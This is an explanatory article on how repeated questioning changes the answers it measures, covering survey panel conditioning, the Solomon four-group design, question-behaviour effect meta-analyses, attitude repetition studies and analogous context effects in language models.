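# How repeated questioning changes the beliefs it measures, in people and in language models

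## What measurement reactivity is and how it is detected

Measurement reactivity is a change in the thing measured that is caused by measuring it. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, gave the example of a trial of weight-control therapy, where the initial weigh-in may itself prompt people to lose weight, whatever the therapy does. Asking people about their opinions might likewise change those opinions. Survey organisations ask the same people the same questions for years, and researchers now do much the same with language models, the programs behind chatbots. In both cases they would like to interpret a changed answer as a changed view, but that interpretation is wrong to the extent that the questioning itself caused the change.

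Suppose a survey company has a panel, a group of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires at intervals. It asks one member five times over two years whether her country should tax carbon emissions, on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support). A user asks a chatbot the same question five times in one long conversation about energy. The first answer is 5 and the last is 7 in both cases.

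The panel member may have changed her answer because petrol got cheaper, or because the first questionnaire made her think about a tax she had never considered. The chatbot has processed several pages about energy, including its own four earlier answers, while she probably can't remember hers. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that some members of a German online panel could remember what they had answered in an earlier round, though most could not after four months or longer.

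### Reactivity, drift and carry-over

A stance is the position that a person or a model gives on a question, as an answer, a rating or a probability. An elicitation is any request for one. Reactivity is then a difference between two averages:

R(t) = E[stance at t | asked earlier] − E[stance at t | not asked earlier]

E is the expected value, the average over many comparable people or many runs of the same model. Survey researchers call the phenomenon panel conditioning and use the same baseline. The chapter *Panel Conditioning* defines it relative to the answers that the same respondents would have given if they were taking part for the first time. Nobody can observe those answers, so researchers have to estimate them from other people. Most of the difficulty lies in finding suitable people.

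The change over time is the sum of drift and reactivity. Drift is the change that would have happened without any elicitation. The panel member's group rose from 5 to 7 on the carbon question over the two years. If people just like them who are first asked the question at the end of that period average 6.5, then 1.5 points of the rise are drift and 0.5 are reactivity.

Drift can be large and sudden. In a wartime classroom study that Campbell and Stanley describe, students were reading Nazi propaganda when France fell, and the news seems more likely than the reading to have changed their attitudes. People also get older or bored between measurements. Even when nobody has changed, if a researcher questions only those who first gave extreme answers again, their second answers will on average be milder, because chance tends to have pushed their first answers toward the extreme. In Campbell and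 Stanley's artificial data, where two sets of scores have a mean of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, people who scored 7 the first time average 8.5 the second.

Carry-over is the influence of an earlier question or answer on a later answer. It can be strong even when the average shows no reactivity. If an early question raises half the panel's answers by a point and lowers the other half's by a point, the mean stays the same. The formula therefore needs to be applied to more than the mean. The table lists five quantities that earlier questioning might change, with invented figures. "Veterans" have answered before and "newcomers" have not.

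| What may change | What the researcher compares | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average stance | Newcomers average 6.5, veterans 7.0 |
| Extremity | Average distance from the middle of the scale | Newcomers split between 4 and 6, veterans between 2 and 8 |
| Stability | Match between one answer and the next | Correlation of 0.6 among newcomers, 0.8 among veterans |
| Sensitivity to new evidence | Movement after the same report or argument | Newcomers move by 1.4 points, veterans by 0.8 |
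| Later behaviour | Share who act on the matter | 30 in 100 newcomers sign a petition, 34 in 100 veterans |

Measuring the stability of an opinion requires asking each person at least twice, so studies of stability compare people who have been questioned few times before with people who have been questioned many times. Being questioned can also affect more than opinions. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) cites randomised studies in which people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness later reported more anxiety than people who had not.

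### Agreement between repeated answers

If the panel member answers 5 all five times, the questionnaires may still have affected her answers. She might have moved to 7 if nobody had asked her before, but kept to 5 because she did not want to seem fickle. Reactivity would then be minus 2. A change in her answers wouldn't establish reactivity either, since a move from 5 to 7 may be only drift, or random variation because she never had a settled number in mind.

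In *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024) used four waves (rounds of questionnaires) of an Australian panel to test the theory that repeated questions make people reflect, which firms up their attitudes and makes their answers more consistent from wave to wave. Across 33 items, panel members were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent. They considered even the increases in consistency weak evidence for the theory, because some attitudes hardly vary in anyone, and some respondents repeat an old answer or pick one with little effort.

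Comparing experienced respondents with new ones comes closer to the definition of reactivity. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* compared the answers of 981 trained respondents and 2,809 new ones to the same nine questions, and found conditioning only in the questions that tested knowledge. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) used records from 2006, 2008 and 2010 and found convincing evidence of conditioning in at least some items of that long-running American survey. The two results are compatible because nine questions are a small sample of what surveys ask.

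Such comparisons can mislead because veterans are the people who stayed in the panel, and they may differ from those who left. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* (Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner, 2025) describes a 23-wave Austrian election panel in which people over 40 took part in roughly two to three more waves than people in their thirties. A gap between veterans and newcomers in such a panel could therefore be a gap between age groups. Weighting the sample can correct for age, but not for characteristics that nobody recorded.

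Reactivity does not necessarily make answers worse, either, and its direction cannot safely be assumed in advance. Pew Research Center (2021) found no sign of large-scale harm in its own American panel. It interpreted the declines in reported frequencies as a probable gain in honesty, reasoning that people overreport good behaviour such as voting until they trust the researcher. That may be right for Pew's panel, but Pennay and colleagues found a small shift towards socially desirable answers across 13 items in theirs.

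### The Solomon four-group design

Random assignment removes the doubt about whether people who were questioned earlier already differed from the others. If a coin toss decides who gets the early question, the two groups should be alike in everything else, within known statistical limits. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon applied random assignment of the early question to experiments that also contain a treatment, such as a lesson or a persuasive message.

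The usual experiment of that kind measures the outcome in everyone before the treatment (the pretest), treats half the participants, and then measures everyone again. If the pretest shifts every later answer by the same amount, the shift cancels when the researcher subtracts one half's results from the other's. This is why French and colleagues insist that reactivity does not by itself bias a trial. The pretest becomes a problem when it changes how people respond to the treatment. Campbell and Stanley imagine an audience watching *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against antisemitism, and suppose it is made so smoothly that some viewers enjoy the love story and miss the social problem. Viewers who have just completed a 100-item test on antisemitism will probably notice it. The film's measured effect would then hold only for audiences who take the test.

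Solomon's remedy was to make the pretest a second treatment. Chance sorts people into four groups: pretest and treatment, pretest only, treatment only, and neither. Everyone takes the final measurement, the post-test. Here are invented post-test means for a message in favour of the carbon tax, on the same scale from 0 to 10:

| | Message | No message | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
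| No pretest | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Effect of the pretest | −0.4 | +0.2 | |

The message raises support by 0.8 among people who stated their view beforehand and by 1.4 among people who did not. The difference, −0.6, is the interaction between pretest and treatment. An ordinary experiment, which has only the top row, would find an effect of 0.8 and give no sign that the effect is larger without a pretest.

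The bottom row is the formula for reactivity, applied twice. Among people who never saw the message, an earlier question raised support by 0.2. Among people who did, it lowered support by 0.4. Averaged together these come to −0.1, which a hasty analyst would report as no effect of pretesting. As an equation, with T and P equal to 1 for people who got the treatment and the pretest and 0 otherwise:

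post-test mean = 5.0 + 1.4 T + 0.2 P − 0.6 (T × P)

The right estimate of the message's effect depends on where the researcher wants to use the result. Voters rarely fill in a questionnaire before they see a campaign advertisement, so the unpretested figure of 1.4 is the better guide for a campaign. Campbell and Stanley point out that the pretested figure may be more relevant in schools, where tests are routine.

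The design needs a large sample to detect an interaction. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of σ in their answers, the standard error is σ/√n for the overall treatment effect and twice that, 2σ/√n, for the interaction. If σ = 2 and n = 100, the message's average effect of 1.1 has a standard error of 0.2 and is easy to distinguish from noise. The interaction of −0.6 has a standard error of 0.4 and could easily be noise. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the conventional 5 per cent threshold, the researcher would need about 350 people per group, or 1,400 in all.

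Few real studies come near what this arithmetic demands. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, searched for Solomon experiments on behaviour outside the laboratory and found ten that met their criteria. The main effects of the early assessment were inconsistent and the evidence for interactions was thin. Two of the studies show how differently the four cells can fall out:

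| | Intervention | No intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condom use among Norwegian pupils, early questionnaire | 70% | 51% | +19 points |
| Condom use, no early questionnaire | 43% | 52% | −9 points |
| Cervical screening among Cherokee women, early interview | 71% | 65% | +6 points |
| Cervical screening, no early interview | 76% | 63% | +13 points |

In Norway, training pupils as sex educators seemed to work only on those who had first answered questions about their own behaviour. Among the Cherokee women, health education seemed to do about twice as much for those who had not been interviewed, the same pattern as in the invented example. Neither result is strong evidence. In the Norwegian study, one group had 49 people, dropout appears to have differed between groups, and the differences in outcome were no longer statistically significant at twelve months. In the Cherokee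 study, the reported test for an interaction between the interview and the education was not significant.

In *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health*, Guo and Geng (2026) assigned 120 Chinese students to the four groups for a twelve-week exercise programme, and 107 finished. Pretesting shifted two of the three self-reported outcomes, but they found no sign that it interacted with the programme. However, with about 27 people per group, the standard error of the interaction is nearly 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could have missed an interaction of half a standard deviation.

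French and colleagues recommend a full Solomon design only when several features of a trial suggest serious bias from measurement. A simpler alternative is to drop the pretest and keep only the two groups that don't receive one. Randomisation still makes the groups comparable, and no reaction to a pretest can affect the estimated treatment effect. However, the researcher can't estimate how large that reaction would have been.

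### What is different about a language model

A language model reads text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text the model reads at each step is called its context. In a chat, the context normally includes the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The chatbot's fifth answer on the carbon tax therefore depends directly on the wording of its first four.

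The drawing of tokens is called sampling, and because of it two identical contexts can produce different answers. A single pair of answers that differ is thus weak evidence of anything. Often the researcher can do better and look at the probabilities themselves. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, or logit, x, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(x(i)/τ) / Σ exp(x(j)/τ)

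The sum runs over all the candidates, and τ is a setting called temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.58 at τ = 3.3.

A choice between answers A and B can be conveniently summarised by the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p(A)/p(B). Dividing the probabilities cancels the sum in the formula, and taking the logarithm leaves (x(A) − x(B))/τ, the difference between the scores divided by the temperature. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, 2.2 means 90 per cent for A, and negative values favour B. Log-odds can show changes that are not visible in the answers. A model whose probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.6 will still usually answer A, but its log-odds will have dropped from 2.2 to 0.4. Log-odds also make the effect of evidence easy to calculate. Under the ordinary rules of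 probability, a fact twice as likely if A is true as if B is true should add 0.69, the logarithm of 2, whatever the starting log-odds. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the final probabilities depend on the reasoning sampled, so the researcher has to average over many runs.

The larger difference is that researchers can observe what a model would have said without the earlier questions. They can't undo the effect of questioning a person, which is why Solomon needed four groups of different people. A conversation with a model is text, so a researcher can copy it, ask a question in the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. The original conversation then continues without the question or answer. This is called a forked question, while an in-context question stays in the conversation along with its answer. To measure reactivity in the carbon-tax case, a researcher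 would run the energy conversation with and without the four earlier questions, ask about the carbon tax at the end of both versions, and repeat the process enough times to average out random variation from sampling.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models two-choice questions, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a given city, and calculated the model's confidence from the logits of its first answer. They then asked the question again, with the first answer either visible to the model or replaced by "xx". The researchers therefore always knew the first answer and the model's confidence in it, even in the half of the conditions where the model could not see that answer. They describe this as impossible with human participants.

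Copying has limits. Some chat products store notes about a user outside the conversation, and deleting a question from the text does not delete it from those notes. Removing a question also shortens the context, and replacing it with "xx" makes the text slightly odd. Kumaran and colleagues therefore used the condition with a hidden answer and no advice as a baseline, since any change of answer in that condition reflects sampling and sensitivity to small differences in wording.

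Researchers in this field often refer to a model's "beliefs". Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use the word for two observable things: the answers a model gives about what it believes, and the actions it chooses when a task forces it to take a side, such as picking one tool over another. They leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to either, and note that people's stated beliefs can also differ from their underlying ones. They define a shift in belief as a change in the probability of an answer y to a question x when the model is given some context c, from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where ∅ is an empty context. Context can cause such shifts even when nobody has asked for the model's view along the way, so a comparison with an empty context does not isolate reactivity. Isolating it requires comparing two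 contexts that differ only in whether they include the earlier question and its answer.

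## Asking about future behaviour: the question-behaviour effect

The question-behaviour effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by asking them about it. For example, if a clinic posts out a questionnaire about flu vaccination, more of the recipients may get vaccinated than otherwise would. Researchers have tested for this effect in more than a hundred experiments, some with thousands of participants. The early results were striking, but later, larger trials have mostly found much smaller effects.

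### The first experiments

People make flattering predictions about their own behaviour. When asked whether they would do a good deed, more of them say yes than would actually do it. In experiments published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked one group to predict whether they would do something, while a second group made no prediction. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) reports that 31 per cent of those who made a prediction went on to do something socially desirable, against 4 per cent of the others. For an undesirable act, 40 per cent of those who made a prediction did it, against 68 per cent of the others. Sherman called such errors of prediction self-erasing, because making the prediction moved behaviour towards it.

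In 1987 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues applied the idea to elections. They telephoned students just before polling day and asked some of them to predict whether they would vote. All of them said they would, and according to official voter rolls they voted at a substantially higher rate than students who made no prediction. The effect was weaker in a companion experiment on registering to vote. Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, quote Greenwald's argument that even the weaker effect could matter in a large electorate.

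Later work on voting did not confirm this. Wilding and colleagues pooled eight voting tests and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) ran from −0.03 to 0.16, which is compatible with no effect or a modest one.

In 1993, Vicki Morwitz and colleagues found that asking people whether they intended to buy a personal computer made them more likely to buy one. Companies use surveys of buying intentions to forecast sales, so these surveys can change the sales they are meant to predict. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) report in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* that the effect was stronger among people who had never owned a personal computer. They also describe a study of exercise in which 26 per cent of students who had stated their intentions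 reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 per cent of the rest.

### How large the effect is

Several teams have combined such experiments in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. Two of these reviews include only randomised trials on health. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) adds ten newer trials to the set in *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015). The five reviews share many primary studies, and some share authors, so their results are not independent.

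They report standardised differences. Each is the difference between the average outcomes of the questioned group and the other group, divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. A common approximation is that a standardised difference of d shifts the log-odds by 1.81 × d. If 60 in 100 people would get a flu vaccination without any questionnaire, the log-odds are 0.41. An effect of 0.1 adds 0.18, which gives 0.59, or 64 per cent, so about four more people per hundred would get vaccinated. The last column of the table applies the same conversion to each estimate.

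| Review | Evidence | Average effect | Vaccinated per 100, if 60 without a questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies, published and unpublished, any behaviour | about 0.28 | 71 |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests of intention or prediction questions, any behaviour | 0.24 | 70 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests of any kind of question, any behaviour | 0.14 | 66 |
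| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised trials, health behaviour | 0.09 | 64 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised trials, health behaviour | 0.06 | 63 |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered trials only | 6 randomised trials, health behaviour | −0.02 | 59 |

The gain in percentage points depends on how common the behaviour already is. If 5 in 100 people would do something without being asked, an effect of 0.1 raises that to about 6. By the same formula, the rise from 4 to 31 per cent in Sherman's study corresponds to a standardised difference of about 1.3, more than twenty times the average that Miles and colleagues found.

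### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which kinds of experiment each team included. Wilding and colleagues found an average of 0.07 in studies they classed as randomised controlled trials and 0.20 in the rest. The first figure is close to the 0.09 and 0.06 of the two health reviews. Their eight studies with a Solomon design averaged 0.02, though with a wide margin of error. Spangenberg and colleagues required random assignment and still arrived at the highest estimate, but they also accepted outcomes short of behaviour, such as stated intentions and signed commitments, which are presumably easier to shift.

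In Wood and colleagues' data, the effect also varied by setting and sample. It averaged 0.38 in laboratory studies and 0.17 in field studies, and 0.31 among students and 0.12 among other people. But 91 per cent of the laboratory studies measured behaviour straight after the question, compared with 4 per cent of the field studies. A laboratory study might ask people about chocolate and offer them some a few minutes later, while a field study might ask about cancer screening and check the records after six months. Because setting and delay are so closely linked, nobody can tell from these data which of them is responsible.

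Part of the gap between the two 2015 reviews comes from how they classified behaviours. Wood and colleagues classed blood donation as prosocial behaviour, whereas the health review classed it as health behaviour. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a commentary on Wood's review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) reclassified the health trials using Wood's categories. The average effect for health behaviour in the narrow sense rose to 0.14, still about half the 0.29 that Wood and colleagues had found.

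Some of the larger effects in individual studies come from a mistake in the analysis. Suppose a clinic posts a questionnaire about screening to 1,000 people and 600 return it. Those 600 were probably more likely to attend screening anyway, so if the researcher compares only them with the whole control group, the questionnaire will seem to work even if it did nothing. In the seven studies in Wilding and colleagues' review that reported both analyses, the average effect was 0.42 when counting only people who had answered and 0.08 when counting everyone assigned to the questionnaire. Wood and colleagues counted everyone assigned wherever a study offered both analyses, so this mistake does not explain their higher average.

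#### Self-reports and reminders

Another worry is that people who have just filled in a questionnaire about exercise know what interests the researcher, and might report more exercise without doing more. Of the 41 studies in Rodrigues and colleagues' review, 29 relied on self-reports, and only 19 stated that participants did not know which group they were in. But false reporting cannot explain the whole effect. Miles and colleagues found the same average effect, 0.06, for self-reported outcomes and for outcomes taken from records or observation. In Wood and colleagues' data, the objectively measured effects were, if anything, slightly larger. Spangenberg and colleagues did find larger effects in self-reports, but the effect remained when researchers observed the behaviour.

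Studies are harder to interpret when the questionnaire came with something else. Rodrigues and colleagues compare three large trials on blood donors. In the first, Gaston Godin's team sent reminders and thank-you notes along with the questionnaire, 82 per cent of people returned it, and donations rose. In two later trials, one by the same team, people received no reminders, between about 50 and 65 per cent returned the questionnaire, and donations did not rise. The first trial may have worked because more people answered the questions, or because the reminders and thank-you notes brought people in by themselves. The 2016 commentary therefore proposes testing whether a questionnaire changes behaviour more than a plain reminder does, a question that matters for public health.

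#### Unpublished results and preregistered trials

Researchers can easily send a questionnaire to a random half of the people in another study, and they may never mention it if they find no effect. Four of the five reviews found that small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if such results often go unreported. If every result had been published, chance would have scattered the small studies evenly on both sides of the average. A method called trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back. It lowered Wood and colleagues' estimate from 0.24 to 0.15, with 18 studies added, and Wilding and colleagues' from 0.14 to 0.08, with 20 added. Both corrected estimates remained above zero, but they depend on guesses about unpublished results.

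Preregistration is a better protection. Researchers publicly file their outcomes and analysis before they begin, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result or switch to a more favourable outcome. Rodrigues and colleagues found only one preregistered trial. Miles and colleagues, whose search ended in July 2018, found six, with about 59,000 participants in total. The average effect in these six trials was −0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The 37 trials without preregistration averaged 0.09, well outside that interval.

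Selective publication may have created the effect, at least for health behaviour, but the six trials are also unusual in other ways that could explain their results. One of them, a British trial on bowel-cancer screening, supplied two-thirds of the participants. That trial and another, on registering as an organ donor, asked people how much they would regret not acting. Wood and colleagues had already found smaller effects in studies with regret questions (0.08 against 0.26), possibly because people resent being manipulated. Three more of the six concerned drinking or sexual behaviour, where the average effect is close to zero, although those averages include these trials.

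The question-behaviour effect averaged 0.07 in the 22 trials that Miles and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, and 0.03 in the riskier ones. They conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent, though they concede that it may be an artefact of what gets published. For an ordinary health behaviour outside the laboratory, the evidence is consistent with a true average anywhere from zero to about 0.1.

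### Why asking might change behaviour

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the question-behaviour effect. Most predict that the effect will be larger under some conditions than others, and meta-analysts have used those predictions to test the explanations.

The *attitude accessibility* account is that answering a question brings an existing attitude to mind, which makes people readier to act on it. They should then do more of what they like and less of what they dislike. In a 2004 experiment on chocolate and other candy bars, Morwitz and Gavan Fitzsimons found that a general question about buying intentions made people more likely to choose brands they liked and less likely to choose brands they disliked. However, two other teams found that predicting their own behaviour did not make people's attitudes more accessible. A brief boost to memory also does not easily explain the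 effect on blood donation a year later that Godin's first trial reported. Few studies measured accessibility directly, so Wood and colleagues estimated it from the response rate and the likely favourability of people's attitudes. Their index was weakly related to the size of the question-behaviour effect (p = 0.047) and explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation between studies. It no longer predicted the effect's size once they controlled for other features of the studies.

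*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of noticing that one's conduct doesn't match one's standards. A question about recycling reminds people both that they ought to recycle and that they often haven't, and recycling the next bottle relieves the discomfort. Eric Spangenberg and colleagues found support for this explanation in 2003, when the effect shrank among people who first had a chance to affirm their own worth, which is known to reduce dissonance. However, people with a strong preference for being consistent were no more susceptible than others, which counts against it. Wood and colleagues rated how uncomfortable each study's participants would probably feel about a mismatch and found no reliable relation with the size of the effect. When Wilding and colleagues reanalysed the same data, they found that more expected discomfort went with smaller effects, the opposite of what the explanation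 predicts. They also found that at the highest level of discomfort, the effect was larger for harder behaviours, which they count as indirect support. Because this pattern emerged from a reanalysis, it needs to be tested on new data.

Wilding and colleagues also describe a then-unpublished experiment that tested these two theories against each other. If people act because they feel dissonance after answering, paying them to answer should weaken the effect, since the money gives them another reason for taking part. In the unpaid condition, 97.8 per cent of people returned a bowel-screening kit, compared with 94.3 per cent of those paid £5 and 94.5 per cent of a control group given an unrelated questionnaire. The result favours dissonance, although the differences are small and almost everybody returned the kit.

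A third idea, *mental simulation*, is that people answer by picturing themselves acting that way, and what is easy to picture comes to seem likely. If so, questions about behaviour that suits people's existing attitudes should have more effect, because that behaviour is easier to picture. Wood and colleagues found the opposite. A related idea, *processing fluency*, is that people find a decision easier the second time and mistake the ease for an inclination. Chris Janiszewski and Elise Chandon found that a question about one new brand of ice cream affected later behaviour, while a question about two brands, or about ice cream in general, did not. If fluency were the general explanation, the effect should grow as the question matches the later behaviour more closely, but neither Wood and colleagues nor Spangenberg and colleagues found that it did.

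Spangenberg and colleagues scored four families of theory on how many of their predictions were correct. Theories based on consistency, including dissonance, got 7 of 12. Theories in which the question sets off an intention that stays active until the person fulfils it got 5 of 10. Theories based on fluency got 2 of 7, and those based on attitudes got 2 of 8. Spangenberg and colleagues call the scores only a rough indicator, which is reasonable because several findings support two theories at once. A theory can also score a point by predicting no difference, a result that a noisy set of studies may easily produce.

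Moderator effects also differ between reviews. Consumer purchases showed the largest effects in Wood and colleagues' review but among the smallest in Spangenberg and colleagues'. Each team used its own ranking as evidence about dissonance, and they reached opposite conclusions. All these comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways. For instance, prediction questions had larger effects than intention questions (0.29 against 0.12), but the studies with intention questions all took place in the field, mostly with long delays.

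The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether people approve of the behaviour. Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 for healthy behaviours and −0.07 for unhealthy ones, though the second was just short of statistical significance. Questions therefore moved people slightly towards what they thought they should do. But in a few experiments, students who had answered questions about skipping class or taking illegal drugs later reported doing it more. Attitude accessibility explains those results more easily than dissonance does, if the students privately liked the behaviour.

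### From behaviour to stances

These experiments measure what people did, and rarely what they thought afterwards. The two health reviews excluded trials whose only outcomes were measures such as intentions or confidence. People can change their behaviour without changing their stance. If attitude accessibility is the right explanation, a woman who approves of giving blood doesn't approve of it any more after the questionnaire, but she has it in mind when the donation van comes round. A question could also change someone's view of blood donation without leading them to donate.

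The best hint that questions can create stances comes from studies in which people thought aloud while filling in health questionnaires. Rodrigues and colleagues cite these studies as evidence that respondents may form beliefs on the spot about matters they had thought little about. That would apply more to the panel member who had never considered a carbon tax until a survey company asked her about it than to someone who has argued about the tax for years.

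There is even less evidence on repetition. The average study in Wood and colleagues' review had 1.3 questions about intentions or predictions. They found no sign that more questions had more effect, but they were unlikely to detect one with so little variation. Rodrigues and colleagues pooled five trials that compared heavier questioning, including repeated rounds, with lighter questioning. The average difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.33, so there could still be a sizeable effect in either direction. One trial in Miles and colleagues' update comes closer to testing repetition. It interviewed 92 young American women every week for a year about pregnancy and contraception, and compared them with 94 who had interviews only at the start and the end. But the weekly questions and the outcome both concerned behaviour rather than beliefs.

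Morwitz and colleagues suggested in 1993 that repeated questions change attitudes themselves by making them more extreme. Morwitz and Fitzsimons found no support for this in their 2004 experiments.

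## Stating the same opinion many times

Social psychologists have asked people to state the same opinion several times in one sitting to test whether repetition makes opinions more extreme. Participants are free to change their answers. They reliably answer faster after repetition, and their answers sometimes become slightly more extreme, but researchers disagree about whether the opinion itself has changed.

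### How repetition could work

The psychologist Russell Fazio described an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it, such as "carbon tax" and "good". An attitude's accessibility is how easily the evaluation comes to mind. Stating an attitude strengthens the link, so people should state it faster the tenth time than the first, though their evaluation need not become more extreme.

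A model by Charles Judd and Markus Brauer suggests how the evaluation could also shift. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact*, illustrates it with invented numbers for someone judging a Timex watch. Each thing she knows about the watch has a value of +1 or −1 and a weight that reflects how certain she is of it, and her evaluation is the weighted sum. She is 80 per cent certain that the watch is cheap, 60 per cent certain that it is trendy and 30 per cent certain that its battery life is short:

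first evaluation = 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.1

The second time, she can also draw on her earlier verdict. Even if she gives it a value of only 0.8 and a weight of 0.2, the sum rises to 1.26, although she has learned nothing new about watches. After many repetitions, the favourable points carry more weight, she no longer considers the battery, and the sum is 2.65. In effect, she counts the same evidence twice, because her earlier verdict already included the price and the battery. The model predicts that repetition alone will change her opinion only if she makes some error like this. If she averaged her evidence instead of adding it up, and gave her earlier verdict its correct value, her opinion would stay the same.

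### Faster and more extreme answers

In 1984 Martha Powell and Fazio had students rate their attitudes to various issues zero, one, three or six times, and then timed their answers to a further question about each issue. The more often students had stated an attitude, the faster they answered, and most of the gain came from the first statement. Powell and Fazio reported that repetition did not affect the ratings or how extreme they were, but they did not publish the averages.

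In *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that the rating scales had obscured an effect. A student who has just circled 6 out of 9 may remember the 6 and circle something similar next time. They gave 150 students a questionnaire in which issues appeared once, three times, five times or not at all. Half the students rated each issue on a 9-point scale, while the other half only chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale. Downing and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from the middle of that scale, at most 14 points.

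Extremity rose with the number of earlier answers among students who had only chosen between two words (p = 0.02), but not among those who had used the 9-point scale. This fits the explanation based on memory, but the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). On a later timed question, both groups answered about an eighth of a second faster on issues they had rated six times than on issues they had never rated.

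In a second experiment, 61 students said aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue, and were told that having no strong feeling was fine. On the 29-point scale, extremity then averaged 7.98 for issues they had not spoken about, 7.78 after one statement, 8.20 after three and 9.08 after five. The overall trend was statistically significant (p = 0.015), though most of the rise came after the third statement. An earlier experiment by Fazio's group found no consistent effect on extremity after four choices between two options, but it had only 18 participants.

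#### Effects of thinking, and effects on related issues

People's views can also become more extreme without their saying anything. In experiments Abraham Tesser and colleagues published in the 1970s, people who spent time thinking about something they already had a view on ended up with a more extreme view. Tesser proposed that thinking makes people's beliefs about a thing more consistent with their overall evaluation of it, because they dwell on what fits and gradually disregard what doesn't.

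Downing and colleagues suggest that people may silently restate their attitude while they think, in which case Tesser's effect would be an effect of repetition. They admit that they have no direct evidence for this. Repetition could also work by making people think, since every question is an occasion to do so. But the students who spoke aloud tended to explain their views less each time an issue came up again, which would be surprising if repetition worked by making people think harder.

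If questions affect opinions by activating memories, they might also affect related opinions. In *Some Dynamic Properties of Attitude Structures*, Judd, Drake and colleagues (1991) first showed that students judged an issue faster just after judging a related one, such as a nuclear test ban after a freeze on nuclear weapons. They then asked 59 students about capital punishment and handgun control, with half the students getting each issue first. Extremity was measured as distance from the midpoint of a 7-point scale, so the maximum was 3. For capital punishment, it averaged 1.63 when that issue came first and 1.93 when it came second. For handgun control, the averages were 1.28 and 1.83.

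Any earlier question might have had this effect, so a further experiment with 105 students included unrelated pairs of issues. Extremity rose from 1.55 on the first issue to 1.88 on the second when the two were related, but fell from 1.60 to 1.51 when they were not. This difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. After Judd and colleagues adjusted for which side people were on, it was also significant on the usual two-tailed test. Between the two issues, students also guessed where six imaginary people stood on the first one. This extra task may be why the effect on a related issue was so large.

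#### Repetition in group discussion

When people who broadly agree discuss an issue, their views tend to become more extreme. The usual explanations are that they hear new arguments for their side, or that they discover others share their view and want to take a stronger position than the rest. But people also repeat their own opinions during a discussion. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) tried to separate the effect of speaking from the effect of listening.

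Researchers formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on at least five political issues. Each student had 15 paired meetings, with 30 seconds in each to state a view on an assigned issue. A fixed schedule made the number of times a student spoke about an issue almost unrelated to the number of times that student heard about it. On a 29-point scale, each extra statement made the speaker's view 0.09 points more extreme (p < 0.02). Each statement heard from someone else added 0.05 points, which was not significant. The number of different people a student heard from seemed to matter more, at 0.21 points per person (p = 0.051).

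After adjustment for starting views, students' opinions ended up 0.97 points more extreme on the issues their groups had discussed than on the ones they had not. Students stated their view on each discussed issue about 2.6 times on average. At 0.09 points per statement, repetition would account for about a quarter of the difference.

In a second experiment, 44 groups of three talked more freely for 16 minutes, and each extra statement went with a rise of 0.29 points. The experimenter counted the statements but did not fix their number, so some students may have spoken more because they were already warming to an issue. In half the groups, one member was secretly told to reuse the others' arguments. Each extra statement went with a rise of 0.44 points in those groups and 0.14 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, in groups whose members were told not to do this. The difference between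 the two kinds of group became significant only when Brauer and colleagues left out one group whose members had said at least 30 times that they knew nothing about the issue. Part of the apparent effect of repetition may therefore come from hearing other people approve.

The table converts these results to the 0-to-10 scale used for the carbon tax, where the maximum extremity is 5.

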